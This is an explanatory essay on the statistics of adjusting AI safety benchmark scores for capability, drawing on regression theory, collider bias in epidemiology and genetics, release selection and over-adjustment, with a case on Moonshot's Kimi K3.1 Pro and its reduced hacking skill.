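In words, the effect of developer at equal capability depends only on the part of "developer" that capability doesn't predict. The theorem takes its name from econometric papers of 1933 and 1963, although *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that statisticians knew equivalent forms earlier. The theorem follows from algebra alone, so it holds in any dataset, regardless of the causal relationships between the variables.

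In the example, the covariance between the adjusted safety score and developer is 0.064, whether or not one first removes capability from developer. The variance of developer (coded 0 for A and 1 for B) is 0.25 before the removal and 0.16 after it. The two calculations are

two-step habit: 0.064 / 0.25 = 0.256

both variables adjusted: 0.064 / 0.16 = 0.4

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that adjusting the predictor is crucial, while adjusting the outcome is optional. The two-step method adjusts only the outcome. With a single predictor, the resulting bias is easy to correct, since dividing the two-step slope by 1 − r² recovers the joint estimate exactly.

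The error bars need a correction too. According to *The Frisch--Waugh--Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), software given only the second regression doesn't account for how many quantities the first one estimated. With 20 models and one capability index, the standard error it usually reports for a single predictor is about 5% too small.

Geneticists may test a huge number of genetic variants, and working with residuals saves them from refitting every covariate each time. *FEMA-Long*, a method for large studies that follow people over time, removes the covariates' effects from both the trait and each variant. Residuals are also useful in plots. Moya-Laraño and Corcobado (2008), in *Plotting partial correlation and regression in ecological studies*, found that about 20% of recent ecological papers plotted the results of a multiple regression against the raw predictor, which can show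 the wrong slope or even the wrong sign. They recommend plotting residuals against residuals instead.

The 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses both versions. Its partial correlations adjust both variables for capability, but its comparison of developers adjusts only the safety ranks. Among seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in adjusted ranks on tests of blackmail and leaking, and 57% on jailbreaks. The true shares are probably higher, because the capability adjustment had already removed some of the difference between developers.

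### When the adjusted effect changes sign

Some biologists distrust joint regression as well. Suppose developer B's models were 1.2 units less capable than A's, rather than 1.2 units more. Their average safety score would be 0.2 lower than A's, yet the joint regression would still estimate that they are 0.4 safer at equal capability. Rogell, Dowling and Husby (2019), in *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences*, warn that such reversals are common when predictors are strongly correlated, and that they can mislead researchers about how a trait evolved.

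*Causation, not collinearity* replies that the raw and adjusted coefficients estimate different quantities, so a difference in sign isn't evidence of bias. Correlation between the predictors doesn't bias the joint estimate. This seems right as far as the statistics go, but Rogell and colleagues are also right that a biologist can't tell from the sign alone which quantity matters.

Correlated predictors make the estimate less precise. If two predictors have correlation r, the standard error is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated and the leftover scatter were the same. That factor is 1.25 at r = 0.6 and 2.3 at r = 0.9. If one developer makes nearly all the capable models, the data contain few comparisons at equal capability, so the error bar should be wide.

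### Residuals on purpose: energy intake in nutrition

Nutritional epidemiologists use residuals deliberately. Large and active people eat more of almost everything, so someone who eats a lot of sugar probably eats a lot of protein too. In 1986 Walter Willett and Meir Stampfer argued that studies of diet and disease should account for total energy intake. The commentary *Total Energy Intake* (2023) reports that their paper has been cited more than 2,886 times and that most studies in the field now adjust for energy intake in some way.

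In the residual method, researchers regress intake of a nutrient on total energy intake and use the residual to predict disease. The US National Cancer Institute's guide, *Learn More about Energy Adjustment*, describes this residual as a measure of what people choose to eat, separate from how much they eat. Using the residual may also cancel some reporting error, since people tend to misreport most foods in the same direction and to a similar degree.

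This method residualizes the predictor, as the theorem requires, so it gives exactly the same coefficient for the nutrient as a joint regression on the nutrient and total energy. Nutrition researchers therefore avoid the 1 − r² bias, but they still have to know what the coefficient means.

Tomova, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research*, simulated the effect of sugar on blood glucose. In their simulation, an extra 100 kilocalories of sugar raises glucose by 5.0 mg/dL if the rest of the diet stays the same. The other sources of energy raise it by 3.0 on average. Treating those sources as one lump, and measuring intake in units of 100 kilocalories, we can write the relation in two ways:

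glucose = 5 × sugar + 3 × other energy

glucose = 2 × sugar + 3 × total energy

The equations are equivalent, since total energy is sugar plus everything else. But the 5 is the effect of adding sugar to a diet. The 2 is the effect of eating sugar in place of other food, because total energy can only stay fixed if other intake falls as sugar rises. The residual method estimates this second effect, and in the simulation it gave 1.94. The small error arises because total energy combines nutrients with different effects.

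Palmgren (1993) writes in *Controlling for total energy intake in regression models for assessing macronutrient effects* that Pike, Bernstein and Peters treated the choice between the main methods as a matter of taste in a 1989 letter in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. That is reasonable as far as the algebra goes, but a reader who mistakes the 2 for the 5 will underestimate the effect of extra sugar. Tomova and colleagues complain that reviews often average the two kinds of estimate. They recommend entering every component of the diet separately, which recovered both effects in their simulation, even when a common cause influenced the whole diet. The estimates are less precise, however, because the regression has more quantities to estimate.

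A capability index is a total of scores on different skills. Suppose a researcher asks how coding skill affects a safety score and adjusts for an index that includes coding benchmarks. Among models with the same index, one that is better at coding must be worse at something else. The coefficient on coding skill therefore reflects having more of that skill and less of others, though the researcher may have wanted the effect of improving coding while other skills stay the same.

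Researchers who use adjusted safety scores to predict something else, such as how often models cause incidents, can make a related mistake. In *Using relative brain size as predictor variable*, Smeele (2022) simulated a trait that depended equally on body size and relative brain size, each with an effect of 1. A joint regression on absolute brain size and body size estimated the brain effect correctly but put the body effect at about zero, because a bigger body with the same absolute brain size means a smaller relative brain, and the two effects cancel. Likewise, a regression of incidents on raw safety score and capability gives the right coefficient for the adjusted safety score, but its capability coefficient compares models with equal raw scores, not equal adjusted scores.

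### The error bar on one model's score

People also use adjusted scores to pick out individual models, and they rarely attach an error bar. To call a model unusually safe for its capability, we need to know how far ordinary models scatter around the baseline. For a new model with capability x, the 95% prediction interval for the adjusted score is

± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of reference models, x̄ is their average capability, and s is the standard deviation of their residuals, calculated with a divisor of n − 2 instead of n. The multiplier t is about 2.1 for 20 reference models. Under the root, the 1 represents the scatter of individual models and the 1/n represents the uncertainty in the height of the line. The last term represents the uncertainty in the line's slope and grows towards the ends of the capability range.

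The scores that *Safety, or Just Capability?* lists for 18 models let us try this out. The safety benchmark is R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the safe records and on the unsafe ones, so guessing scores 50%. With the science exam GPQA as the capability measure, the least-squares baseline is

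expected balanced accuracy = 47.7 + 0.436 × GPQA

The correlation is 0.61 and s is 8.2 points. These are the two highest adjusted scores, the lowest, and two others:

| Model | GPQA | Balanced accuracy | Expected | Adjusted score | 95% interval for an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Lite | 42.0 | 79 | 66.0 | +13.0 | ±18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 85 | 73.5 | +11.5 | ±18.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.0 | 63 | 59.9 | +3.1 | ±18.9 |
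| o3-mini | 77.2 | 76 | 81.4 | −5.4 | ±19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 55 | 68.1 | −13.1 | ±17.9 |

All 18 models fall inside their intervals. The formula is meant for models that weren't used to fit the line, but refitting the line without each model in turn gives the same result. A single model outside its interval would be weak evidence, because if 18 ordinary models each have a 5% chance of falling outside, the chance that at least one does is about 60%.

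Adding models to the panel would hardly narrow the interval, because the 1 under the root doesn't shrink. With the same scatter and an unlimited number of models, the interval would still be about ±16 points. Longer tests wouldn't narrow it much either, because the limited number of questions accounts for only about 2.2 of the 8.2 points of scatter, by a rough calculation from the two tests' lengths. The rest reflects real differences between the models, including any that the straight line or GPQA fails to capture.

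For the same reason, two models can differ from each other even if neither is unusual. If two models have equal GPQA scores, their adjusted scores must differ by about 6 points before we can be reasonably sure that the difference isn't due to the choice of questions. The 18 adjusted scores span only 26 points, so neighbours in the ranking are 1.5 points apart on average. Seven models lie between −1.1 and +4.1, and we can't reliably rank any two of them against each other. The top few models are clearly above the bottom few, but the data don't support most of the exact ranks.

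Models of different capability are even harder to compare, because an error in the slope changes their adjusted scores by different amounts. Mistral-Nemo's adjusted score is 8.5 points above o3-mini's, although its balanced accuracy is 13 points lower. The adjustment uses an estimated slope of 0.436, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.74. If the true slope is below 0.26, o3-mini also has the higher adjusted score. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 18 models as independent when they come from only eight developers.

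## Collider bias: when adjustment creates an association

A joint regression avoids the errors of the two-step method, but it can still give misleading results if it adjusts for the wrong variable. Adjusting for a collider can make something harmful look beneficial, or make two unrelated things look related. The best-known example in epidemiology is a puzzle about mothers who smoke, which took 35 years to explain.

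### The birth-weight paradox

In 1971 Jacob Yerushalmy of the University of California, Berkeley, published an analysis of about 13,000 babies born near San Francisco in the 1960s. Downey reviews the figures in *Causation, Collision, and Confusion*. Smokers' babies were about 6% lighter than nonsmokers' babies and about twice as likely to weigh less than 2,500 grams, the usual cutoff for low birth weight. Within a month of birth, 174 in 1,000 low-weight babies died, compared with 7.8 in 1,000 heavier babies.

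Among white mothers, the babies' death rates were almost equal, at 11.3 per 1,000 for smokers and 11.0 for nonsmokers, although one would expect many more deaths among smokers' babies. Smokers' low-weight babies died at about half the rate of nonsmokers' (114 per 1,000 against 218) and had birth defects about half as often (72 per 1,000 against 147). Yerushalmy concluded that the findings cast doubt on the idea that smoking harms the fetus.

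Yerushalmy noticed the same pattern in short mothers. They had more low-weight babies than tall mothers did, but their low-weight babies died about half as often as those of tall mothers and had fewer birth defects. It is hard to see how having a short mother could prevent a birth defect, so the parallel was a clue that something else explained the smoking figures. Yerushalmy instead took it as a sign that a biological explanation was reasonable.

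In 2006 Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán examined the same pattern in about three million American births from 1991. They compared the infant death rates of smokers' and nonsmokers' babies as a ratio, in which 1 means no difference:

| Comparison | Death rate of smokers' babies relative to nonsmokers' |
|---|---|
| All infants | 1.55 |
| All infants, adjusted for birth weight | 1.05 |
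| Low-weight infants only | 0.79 |

Adjusting for birth weight removed nearly all the apparent harm from smoking, and looking only at small babies turned it into a benefit.

### How a birth defect reverses the comparison

Part of the drop from 1.55 to 1.05 occurs because birth weight is a mediator. Smoking makes babies lighter, and lighter babies die more often, so comparing babies of equal weight leaves out the harm smoking does through birth weight. But this can't explain a ratio below 1, because even if smoking did all its harm that way, the ratio at equal weight would be exactly 1.

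*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) describes a diagram in which birth weight and infant death have an unmeasured common cause, such as a birth defect. Smoking and the defect each have arrows to birth weight and to death, and birth weight has an arrow to death. No arrow connects smoking and the defect, because neither causes the other.

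The diagram contains this path between smoking and death:

smoking → birth weight ← birth defect → death

Two arrows meet at birth weight, so birth weight is a collider on this path. In the whole population, the path creates no association between smoking and defects, since smokers' babies have defects as often as other babies. It does create one among low-weight babies, because smoking can't be the reason a nonsmoker's baby is small, so there is probably another cause, which may be a defect, while smoking may well be the whole reason a smoker's baby is small.

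An invented example shows how the reversal works. Smokers have 10,000 babies and nonsmokers have 10,000, and 200 babies in each group have a serious birth defect. Every baby with a defect has a low birth weight. Among babies without a defect, 400 of the nonsmokers' and 1,000 of the smokers' have a low birth weight. A defect raises the risk of death by 19 percentage points, and smoking raises it by one point whether or not the baby has a defect.

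| Low-weight babies | Nonsmokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With a defect | 200, of whom 40 die (20%) | 200, of whom 42 die (21%) |
| Without a defect | 400, of whom 4 die (1%) | 1,000, of whom 20 die (2%) |
| Together | 600, of whom 44 die (7.3%) | 1,200, of whom 62 die (5.2%) |

Smoking is harmful in both rows, yet smokers' low-weight babies die less often overall because only a sixth of them have a defect, compared with a third of nonsmokers' low-weight babies. In Yerushalmy's data, too, the defect rate among low-weight babies was about twice as high for nonsmokers as for smokers.

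Downey tested the explanation on the 1991 births by keeping only babies with no recorded defect. Among all babies, smokers' babies had the lower death rate in each of the four weight bands between 1,000 and 2,000 grams. Among babies with no recorded defect, smokers' babies had the lower rate in only two of those bands, and by smaller margins. Recorded defects therefore explain some of the reversal but not all of it. Unrecorded defects could explain more. Premature birth could too, because a light baby born at full term usually has better prospects than an equally light one born early.

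Joseph, Razaz and colleagues (2017), in *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, list similar reversals in many other comparisons, including those between twins and single babies, older and younger mothers, and mothers with and without high blood pressure. They favour a different remedy, changing the denominator. The usual death rate at 30 weeks of pregnancy divides deaths by the babies born at 30 weeks. Their rate divides by all the fetuses still in the womb at 30 weeks, most of which will be born later. On this calculation smokers' babies have the higher death rate, as one would expect.

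I think the two accounts are more similar than they look. The usual rate counts only babies who were born early, which selects on something that smoking affects, while the alternative avoids that selection. Joseph and colleagues also accept the usual rate for prognosis. A doctor can correctly tell a mother with dangerously high blood pressure that her 2,000-gram baby's chances are relatively good, but should not tell her that the high blood pressure improved them.

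### How large the bias can be

A causal diagram can show that a bias is possible, but not how large it would be. Some epidemiologists think collider bias is usually too small to make a harmful effect look protective.

Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016) make this case in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, about a finding that obese patients with illnesses such as diabetes seem to live longer than thinner patients with the same illnesses. The proposed explanation has the same form as the one for birth weight. Obesity can cause diabetes, but so can a hidden, deadlier factor, so thin diabetics are more likely to have that factor.

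Sperrin and colleagues calculated the result for a range of effect strengths. When obesity truly multiplied the odds of death by about 2.7, the association reversed only in extreme cases. In one, the hidden factor multiplied the odds of both diabetes and death by about 20, and obesity multiplied the odds of diabetes by the same amount. Doctors would probably have noticed a factor that strong. Sperrin and colleagues add that obesity also appears protective in some studies of the general population, where nobody has selected people by illness.

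Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, give a formula for the largest possible bias when the exposure causes the collider and a hidden factor causes both the collider and the outcome. Let p be the number of times the hidden factor multiplies the risk of the collider, and q the number of times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. For one group, exposed or unexposed, calculate

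pq / (p + q − 1)

and then multiply the results for the two groups. If p and q are both 2 in both groups, the bias can distort a risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.8. If they are 3 the limit is 3.2, and if they are 4 it is 5.2. If either p or q is 1 in both groups, there is no bias at all, because the hidden factor then leaves either the collider or the outcome unaffected.

In the birth weight example, the bias must be a factor of about 1.9 for a true ratio of 1.5 to appear as 0.79. With p and q equal in both groups, each must be at least 2.1. Serious birth defects could easily have effects that strong, so the formula doesn't rule out the explanation. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the bias, and Banack and colleagues point out that a rare hidden factor produces little bias even when its effects are strong. Serious defects are rare, though much less so among low-weight babies.

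Opinion on the birth-weight paradox itself is more favourable to the collider explanation. In *Social disadvantage and infant mortality*, De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2015) say that reasonable strengths for the hidden factor are enough to produce it. Its disappearance from newer data also fits. In American births from 2018, Downey found higher death rates for smokers' babies in every weight band from 1,000 grams up. By then smokers' babies overall were dying at 2.1 times the rate of nonsmokers', up from 1.5 times in 1991, and a bigger harm takes a bigger bias to reverse. (This is only a guess at the reason. By 2018 only 6% of the mothers smoked, and they probably differed from other mothers in more ways than smokers did in 1991.)

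It is still unclear why preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, can appear to protect babies from death. Preeclampsia often leads to early birth. In *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, Loh and Ananth (2025) analysed 203,990 births and found that, apart from its effect through early birth, preeclampsia seemed to reduce the baby's risk of death by 40%. The apparent protection persisted after they accounted for three other complications that might cause both early birth and death. An unmeasured factor would need a strong effect on mortality to explain it.

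The size of the bias also depends on how the variables are connected. Banack and colleagues report that it can be as large as ordinary confounding when the exposure and the outcome both directly affect the collider. It is usually under 5% when the collider is linked to each of them only through a separate hidden common cause, an arrangement called M-bias. It can reach 10% to 25% when the causes interact or are very common.

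### Traits adjusted for a heritable covariate

The problem is easier to see in genetics, because a person's weight can't change the genes they inherited. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test a huge number of genetic variants, one at a time, for an association with a trait such as waist-hip ratio, which indicates where the body stores fat. Waist-hip ratio correlates with body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height, so geneticists often adjust for BMI when they want to find variants that affect where fat is stored rather than how much there is.

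In 2015 Hugues Aschard and colleagues warned that BMI is itself heritable, so many of the variants under test affect it. If both traits are in standard deviations and r is their correlation, the baseline predicts that a person one unit higher in BMI will be r units higher in waist-hip ratio. For a variant with a small effect, the adjusted result is then

adjusted effect = effect on waist-hip ratio − r × effect on BMI

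Suppose r is 0.5 and a variant raises BMI by 0.04 standard deviations without affecting the waist-hip ratio. The adjusted effect is −0.02, so the variant seems to reduce the ratio. Carriers do have slightly lower ratios than other people with the same BMI, but it would be wrong to conclude that the variant lowers the ratio.

The subtraction is harmless in two situations. If the variant has no effect on BMI, there is nothing to subtract. If the two traits correlate only because BMI directly changes the waist-hip ratio, the subtraction removes exactly the effect that passes through BMI and leaves the variant's direct effect. Otherwise, the adjusted result mixes the variant's effects on the two traits. According to *A joint view on genetic variants for adiposity differentiates subtypes*, searches on an adjusted trait therefore also find variants for the covariate, and how much this happens depends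 on the correlation between the trait and the covariate.

It is hard to prove from waist measurements that an association is false, because a variant might really affect both traits. In *A Robust Example of Collider Bias in a Genetic Association Study*, Day, Loh and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by deliberately producing an absurd result. In data on 142,630 people, they tested 694 variants known to affect height. None of the variants were on the sex chromosomes, so they can't determine a person's sex, and none was significantly associated with it. When the researchers adjusted for height, 222 of the 694 became significantly associated with sex by the strict standard of genome-wide studies.

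Sex and genes both affect height, so height is a collider. A woman of 180 cm is much taller for her sex than a man of the same height, so among people of equal height, women carry more of the variants that make people tall. After adjustment for height, these variants all appeared to make a person less likely to be male. The p-value for one of them, the probability of so strong an association arising by chance, fell from 0.99 before the adjustment to 3 × 10⁻³⁴ after it.

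Not every adjusted study shows signs of collider bias. If the bias were causing a search for waist-size variants to pick up BMI variants, we would expect more than half of the variants found to affect adjusted waist size and BMI in opposite directions. *Whole-Genome Sequencing Coupled to Imputation Discovers Genetic Signals for Anthropometric Traits* reports opposite effects for 77 of 146 variants (53%), close to the half expected by chance. With only 146 variants, though, the check could miss a modest excess.

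Adjusted results can also mislead people who reuse them. Mendelian randomisation treats inherited variants as natural experiments to estimate, for instance, whether a larger waist raises blood pressure. *Bias in two-sample Mendelian randomization when using heritable covariable-adjusted summary associations* (Hartwig, Tilling and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations and real data to study the bias that can arise when the published genetic results were already adjusted for another variable. *Multivariable MR Can Mitigate Bias in Two‐Sample MR Using Covariable‐Adjusted Summary Associations* shows that analysts can correct this bias by entering that variable as a second cause. But in its analysis of waist size, BMI and blood pressure, the variants did not separate waist size from BMI well enough to give a usable estimate.

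The same could happen with AI scores. Someone who publishes only adjusted safety scores passes on whatever bias the adjustment created. Publishing each model's raw safety score and capability index beside the adjusted score at least lets others redo the analysis.

### One adjusted score, two possible worlds

To apply the genetic formula to AI, we can replace the variant with a change in training, BMI with capability, and the waist-hip ratio with the safety score. If capability and safety are measured in standard deviations and correlate at 0.6 across models, the baseline has a slope of 0.6.

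Capability and safety could be correlated only because well-funded developers invest in both, and capability has no effect on safety. If a developer then raised a model's capability by one unit without changing its safety, the model's expected safety score would rise by 0.6 and its actual score would stay the same. Its adjusted score would therefore fall by 0.6, making the model look less safe for its capability.

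In another possible world, each unit of capability truly improves safety by 0.6, and funding plays no part. The same change now raises the actual safety score by 0.6 as well, and the adjusted score doesn't move. There could also be a mixture of the two worlds, with half the slope due to capability and half to funding:

| Why capability and safety correlate | Change in safety score | Change in expected score | Change in adjusted score |
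|---|---|---|---|
| Funding only | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Half funding, half capability | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Capability only | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

The correlation and the baseline can be the same whether funding explains the correlation or capability improves safety, so we can't use the residual to tell which is true. Suppose a change in training raises a model's capability by one unit but leaves its safety score the same, which lowers its adjusted score by 0.6. If funding explains the correlation, the change was harmless. If capability improves safety, the change must also have lowered safety by 0.6 units in some other way, cancelling the gain from the extra capability. The scores are identical in both cases, but only the second has a problem the developer would want to fix.

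A joint regression doesn't solve this. Suppose half the models in a panel have the change and half don't, and funding creates a slope of 0.6 within each half. Regressing safety on the change and capability together gives the change a coefficient of −0.6. The path has the same form as in the birth-weight diagram:

change in training → capability ← funding → safety

Among equally capable models, those without the change needed more funding to reach that capability, and the extra funding made them safer. If funding were measured, adding it to the regression would close the path, just as comparing babies with the same defect status does. In this example, comparing the average raw safety scores of the two halves would correctly show zero effect, as long as richer developers were no more likely to adopt the change.

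In this linear case, the bias equals the part of the baseline slope that capability doesn't cause, multiplied by the change in capability. If the slope is 0.6, a light round of safety training that lowers a model's capability by 0.1 units would inflate its adjusted safety score by at most 0.06 units. For a new generation of models that is two units more capable, the adjusted score could be as much as 1.2 units too low. Epidemiologists' reassurance that collider bias is usually small may therefore hold for small changes to one model, but it is much less reliable for comparisons across generations or between small and large models.

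Many safety scores correlate with capability, and there is evidence for both explanations, including the objection that newer models are more capable and also get more safety training. But no one knows how much of the slope each one accounts for on any major benchmark. The change that raises capability and leaves safety alone is hypothetical. Day and colleagues' results suggest that, before adjusting, a developer can check whether a given change affects capability at all. If it doesn't, this particular bias can't arise.

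### Selection for release

Collider bias can affect a safety comparison even without adjustment, because choosing which models to compare can hold a collider fixed. Outside researchers mostly test released models. If a developer considers both safety and capability when deciding what to release, release is a common effect of the two, like admission to the school that selects for both good grades and sporting talent.

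Suppose that, across all the models developers train, safety and capability are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model is released only if the two add up to more than 1. About 24% of models pass. Among these, the correlation between safety and capability is about −0.62, because a highly capable model can pass with mediocre safety, while a weak model has to be very safe.

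A baseline fitted to the released models is then

expected safety = 1.48 − 0.62 × capability

whereas a baseline fitted to all trained models would be flat at 0. The two baselines can rank the same models in opposite orders:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Adjusted score, all trained models | Adjusted score, released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Q | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | −0.28 |

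Model Q is safer than model P, and capability has no effect on safety here. Yet Q scores below the baseline for released models, and P scores above it. This happens because Q is being compared with other weak models that were released only because they were exceptionally safe.

The second set of scores still fairly describes the released models, which are the only ones a buyer can choose. Q is less safe than the average released model of its capability. But it would be a mistake to conclude from these scores that capability makes models less safe, or that P's developer did better safety work.

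Selection can also hide a real relation. If safety and capability correlate at 0.6 among all trained models, the same release rule lowers the correlation to about 0.02 among released models. A researcher who found no correlation in a panel of public models could wrongly conclude that no adjustment was needed.

Other release rules have other effects. A developer might require more safety from more capable models because they can do more damage. Suppose safety and capability are again independent, and the developer holds back any model whose capability exceeds its safety by more than 1. About 76% of models are released, and among these the correlation between safety and capability is about +0.30. So we need to know how the developer decides to predict even the direction of the bias.

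Selecting models on capability alone is safer. If researchers drop weak models because they can't carry out the test's requests, the average safety score at each remaining level of capability stays the same, so the true baseline doesn't change. This holds only if the cut-off doesn't also depend on the safety result.

Developers test models before release and don't release every model they train, so some selection occurs. But the rules and numbers above are invented, and no public dataset compares the safety scores of released and unreleased models. Release decisions also depend on cost, timing and competition, which would weaken the effect. A developer could measure the effect by running the same safety and capability tests on every model that reached final release review, then publishing the correlation between the two scores with and without the models it held back.

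## Over-adjustment: when capability is part of the risk

Some safety work succeeds by making a model less capable. If a developer deletes hacking material from the training data and the model gets worse at hacking, the people it might have attacked are safer. But an adjusted score compares the model only with others of equal capability, and if hacking counts towards capability, the comparison leaves out the benefit. Epidemiologists call this mistake over-adjustment. It can happen without a collider and even with perfect measurements.

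In *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) define over-adjustment bias as controlling for a variable on the causal path from an exposure to an outcome, or for an effect of such a variable. Epidemiologists had previously used "over-adjustment" loosely, sometimes for any adjustment that made an estimate worse.

Over-adjustment differs from unnecessary adjustment, which leaves the estimate the same on average and affects only its precision. Suppose a company tries a new training step on some of its models, and the grading is split at random between two judge models. If one judge is stricter, the choice of judge affects a model's safety score but has nothing to do with the training step. Adjusting for the judge narrows the error bar without changing the expected estimate. Adjusting for something that influences only which models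 got the step could widen the error bar instead. More data can make up for lost precision, but it doesn't fix over-adjustment, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of a cause includes every route by which it changes the outcome. A direct effect leaves out the route through a particular mediator.

Schisterman and colleagues illustrate the difference with about 10 million American births from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies, a difference of 274 deaths per 100,000 births. Among babies of similar birth weight, the ratio was 2.03 and the difference was 228 deaths. A woman deciding whether to smoke needs the larger figures, since smoking will probably also make her baby smaller. A doctor would want to know how much harm would remain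 if a treatment could protect the baby's growth, and the smaller figures are closer to that.

Neither pair reliably estimates the causal effect of smoking. The larger figures are not adjusted for income or other differences between smokers and nonsmokers, and the smaller ones may be distorted by the collider bias behind the birth-weight paradox.

For AI, we can write the same distinction as two equations, where "step" is 1 for a model that had a certain training step and 0 for one that didn't:

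capability = c + k × step

safety score = s + d × step + b × capability

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

total effect of the step = d + bk

direct effect = d

Adjusting for capability estimates d, as long as nothing unmeasured affects both capability and safety. The company usually wants d + bk.

Suppose each unit of capability lowers a safety score by 8 points, as might happen on a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose also that a training step works only by removing knowledge, which lowers the capability index by 0.5. The total effect is −8 × −0.5 = +4 points, but d is 0, so the adjusted effect is zero.

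Over-adjustment does not always shrink an effect towards zero, though people often describe it that way. A newer paper on the problem makes this point in its title, *Not always towards the null*. Suppose each unit of capability raises the safety score by 5 points, and a training step directly raises the score by 1 point but lowers capability by 0.4 units. The total effect is 1 − 2 = −1, so the step makes the model less safe. The adjusted effect is +1, which would lead the company to keep a step it should drop.

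### Adjusting for causes and consequences of capability

A capability index is only a noisy measure of true capability. Schisterman and colleagues derive what happens when researchers adjust for a noisy consequence of the mediator instead of the mediator itself. In terms of reliability, the share of the index's variance that comes from true capability, the effect that passes through capability shrinks to

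(1 − reliability) × bk

Here one has to calculate the capability index's reliability among models with the same training step. If that reliability is 0.8, the step that truly adds 4 points through capability appears to add only 0.8 points after adjustment. A less reliable index would hide less of the benefit.

Adjusting for a cause of the mediator is safer. Schisterman and colleagues show that this leaves the total effect intact if the exposure doesn't influence that cause. For AI, training compute could be such a cause, since a developer often fixes the compute budget before deciding what to filter out of the data. So could the capability of the base model, if the safety work comes later. Adjusting for either would help compare models with similar starting points without removing the safety work's effect on capability.

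Epidemiologists often don't work out which variables are mediators. *Not always towards the null* cites a review in which about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors adjusted every factor for all the others. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* examined 84 reviews and found that only four clearly defined both their confounders and mediators. Two drew causal diagrams.

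### The Kimi K3.1 Pro example

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided an unusually clear AI case in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both before the release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

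Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

To treat this as a safety score, take the share of tasks the model failed to solve, which rose from 9.5% to 19.0%. The removals therefore improved the score by 9.5 points. How much of this an adjusted score would show depends on what goes into the capability index. Suppose the index is a plain average of ten standardised benchmarks, all equally correlated with each other, and the hacking test is one of them. The baseline then predicts that a model one unit higher on the index will be one standard deviation better at hacking,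 which gives these results:

| What the removals did to the capability measure | Change in safety score | Change in expected score | Change in adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test is not in the index, and the index is unchanged | +9.5 | 0 | +9.5 |
| Hacking test is one of ten benchmarks, and only it fell | +9.5 | +0.95 | +8.55 |
| All ten benchmarks fell by the same number of standard deviations | +9.5 | +9.5 | 0 |
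| Hacking test is the only capability measure | +9.5 | +9.5 | 0 |

So adjusting for a broad capability index would hide little of the gain if the removals affected only hacking. The adjustment cancels the whole gain if the capability measure is hacking skill itself, or if the removals made the model worse at everything.

The earlier advice to match the capability measure to the test works when the aim is to separate an agent's willingness to misbehave from its skill. For a test of dangerous skill, a closely matched measure is the worst choice, because the closer the match, the more of the danger the adjustment removes from the score. For example, finding a flaw in a program and writing a working exploit draw on much the same abilities as ordinary programming.

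### Safer than it would have been, more dangerous than before

The comparison with the unfiltered version estimates what the removals achieved, but it doesn't show whether the released model is safe. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model's predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The new model scored 47.7 percentage points higher, which makes it more dangerous than Kimi K3 by this measure, even though the removals lowered its score by 9.5 points.

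Even the 9.5 points may overstate the protection, because an attacker can often choose among several flaws and needs only one exploit to work. If there were two flaws and the chances of exploiting each were independent, the filtered model would exploit at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the unfiltered model.

Moonshot's defence of the release is also relative, but the comparison is with rival models rather than a capability baseline. As Maier explains, the company says it doesn't want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A joint British and American evaluation gives some independent support to a similar claim about the previous model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the latest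 frontier models.

This is a reasonable argument about added risk. If criminals can already use a stronger model, a weaker one may not help them much. But a company can block users of a closed model or withdraw it. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so being slightly behind the closed models doesn't make an open model slightly less risky.

### Propensity times ability

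Many safety tests measure how often a model tries to do something harmful. This is its propensity. The harm it causes also depends on its ability, meaning how often it succeeds when it tries:

expected harm = propensity × ability

In an invented example, model M attempts something harmful in 2% of cases and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it causes harm in 0.2% of cases. Model N attempts harm in only 1% of cases but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, so it causes harm in 0.8% of cases.

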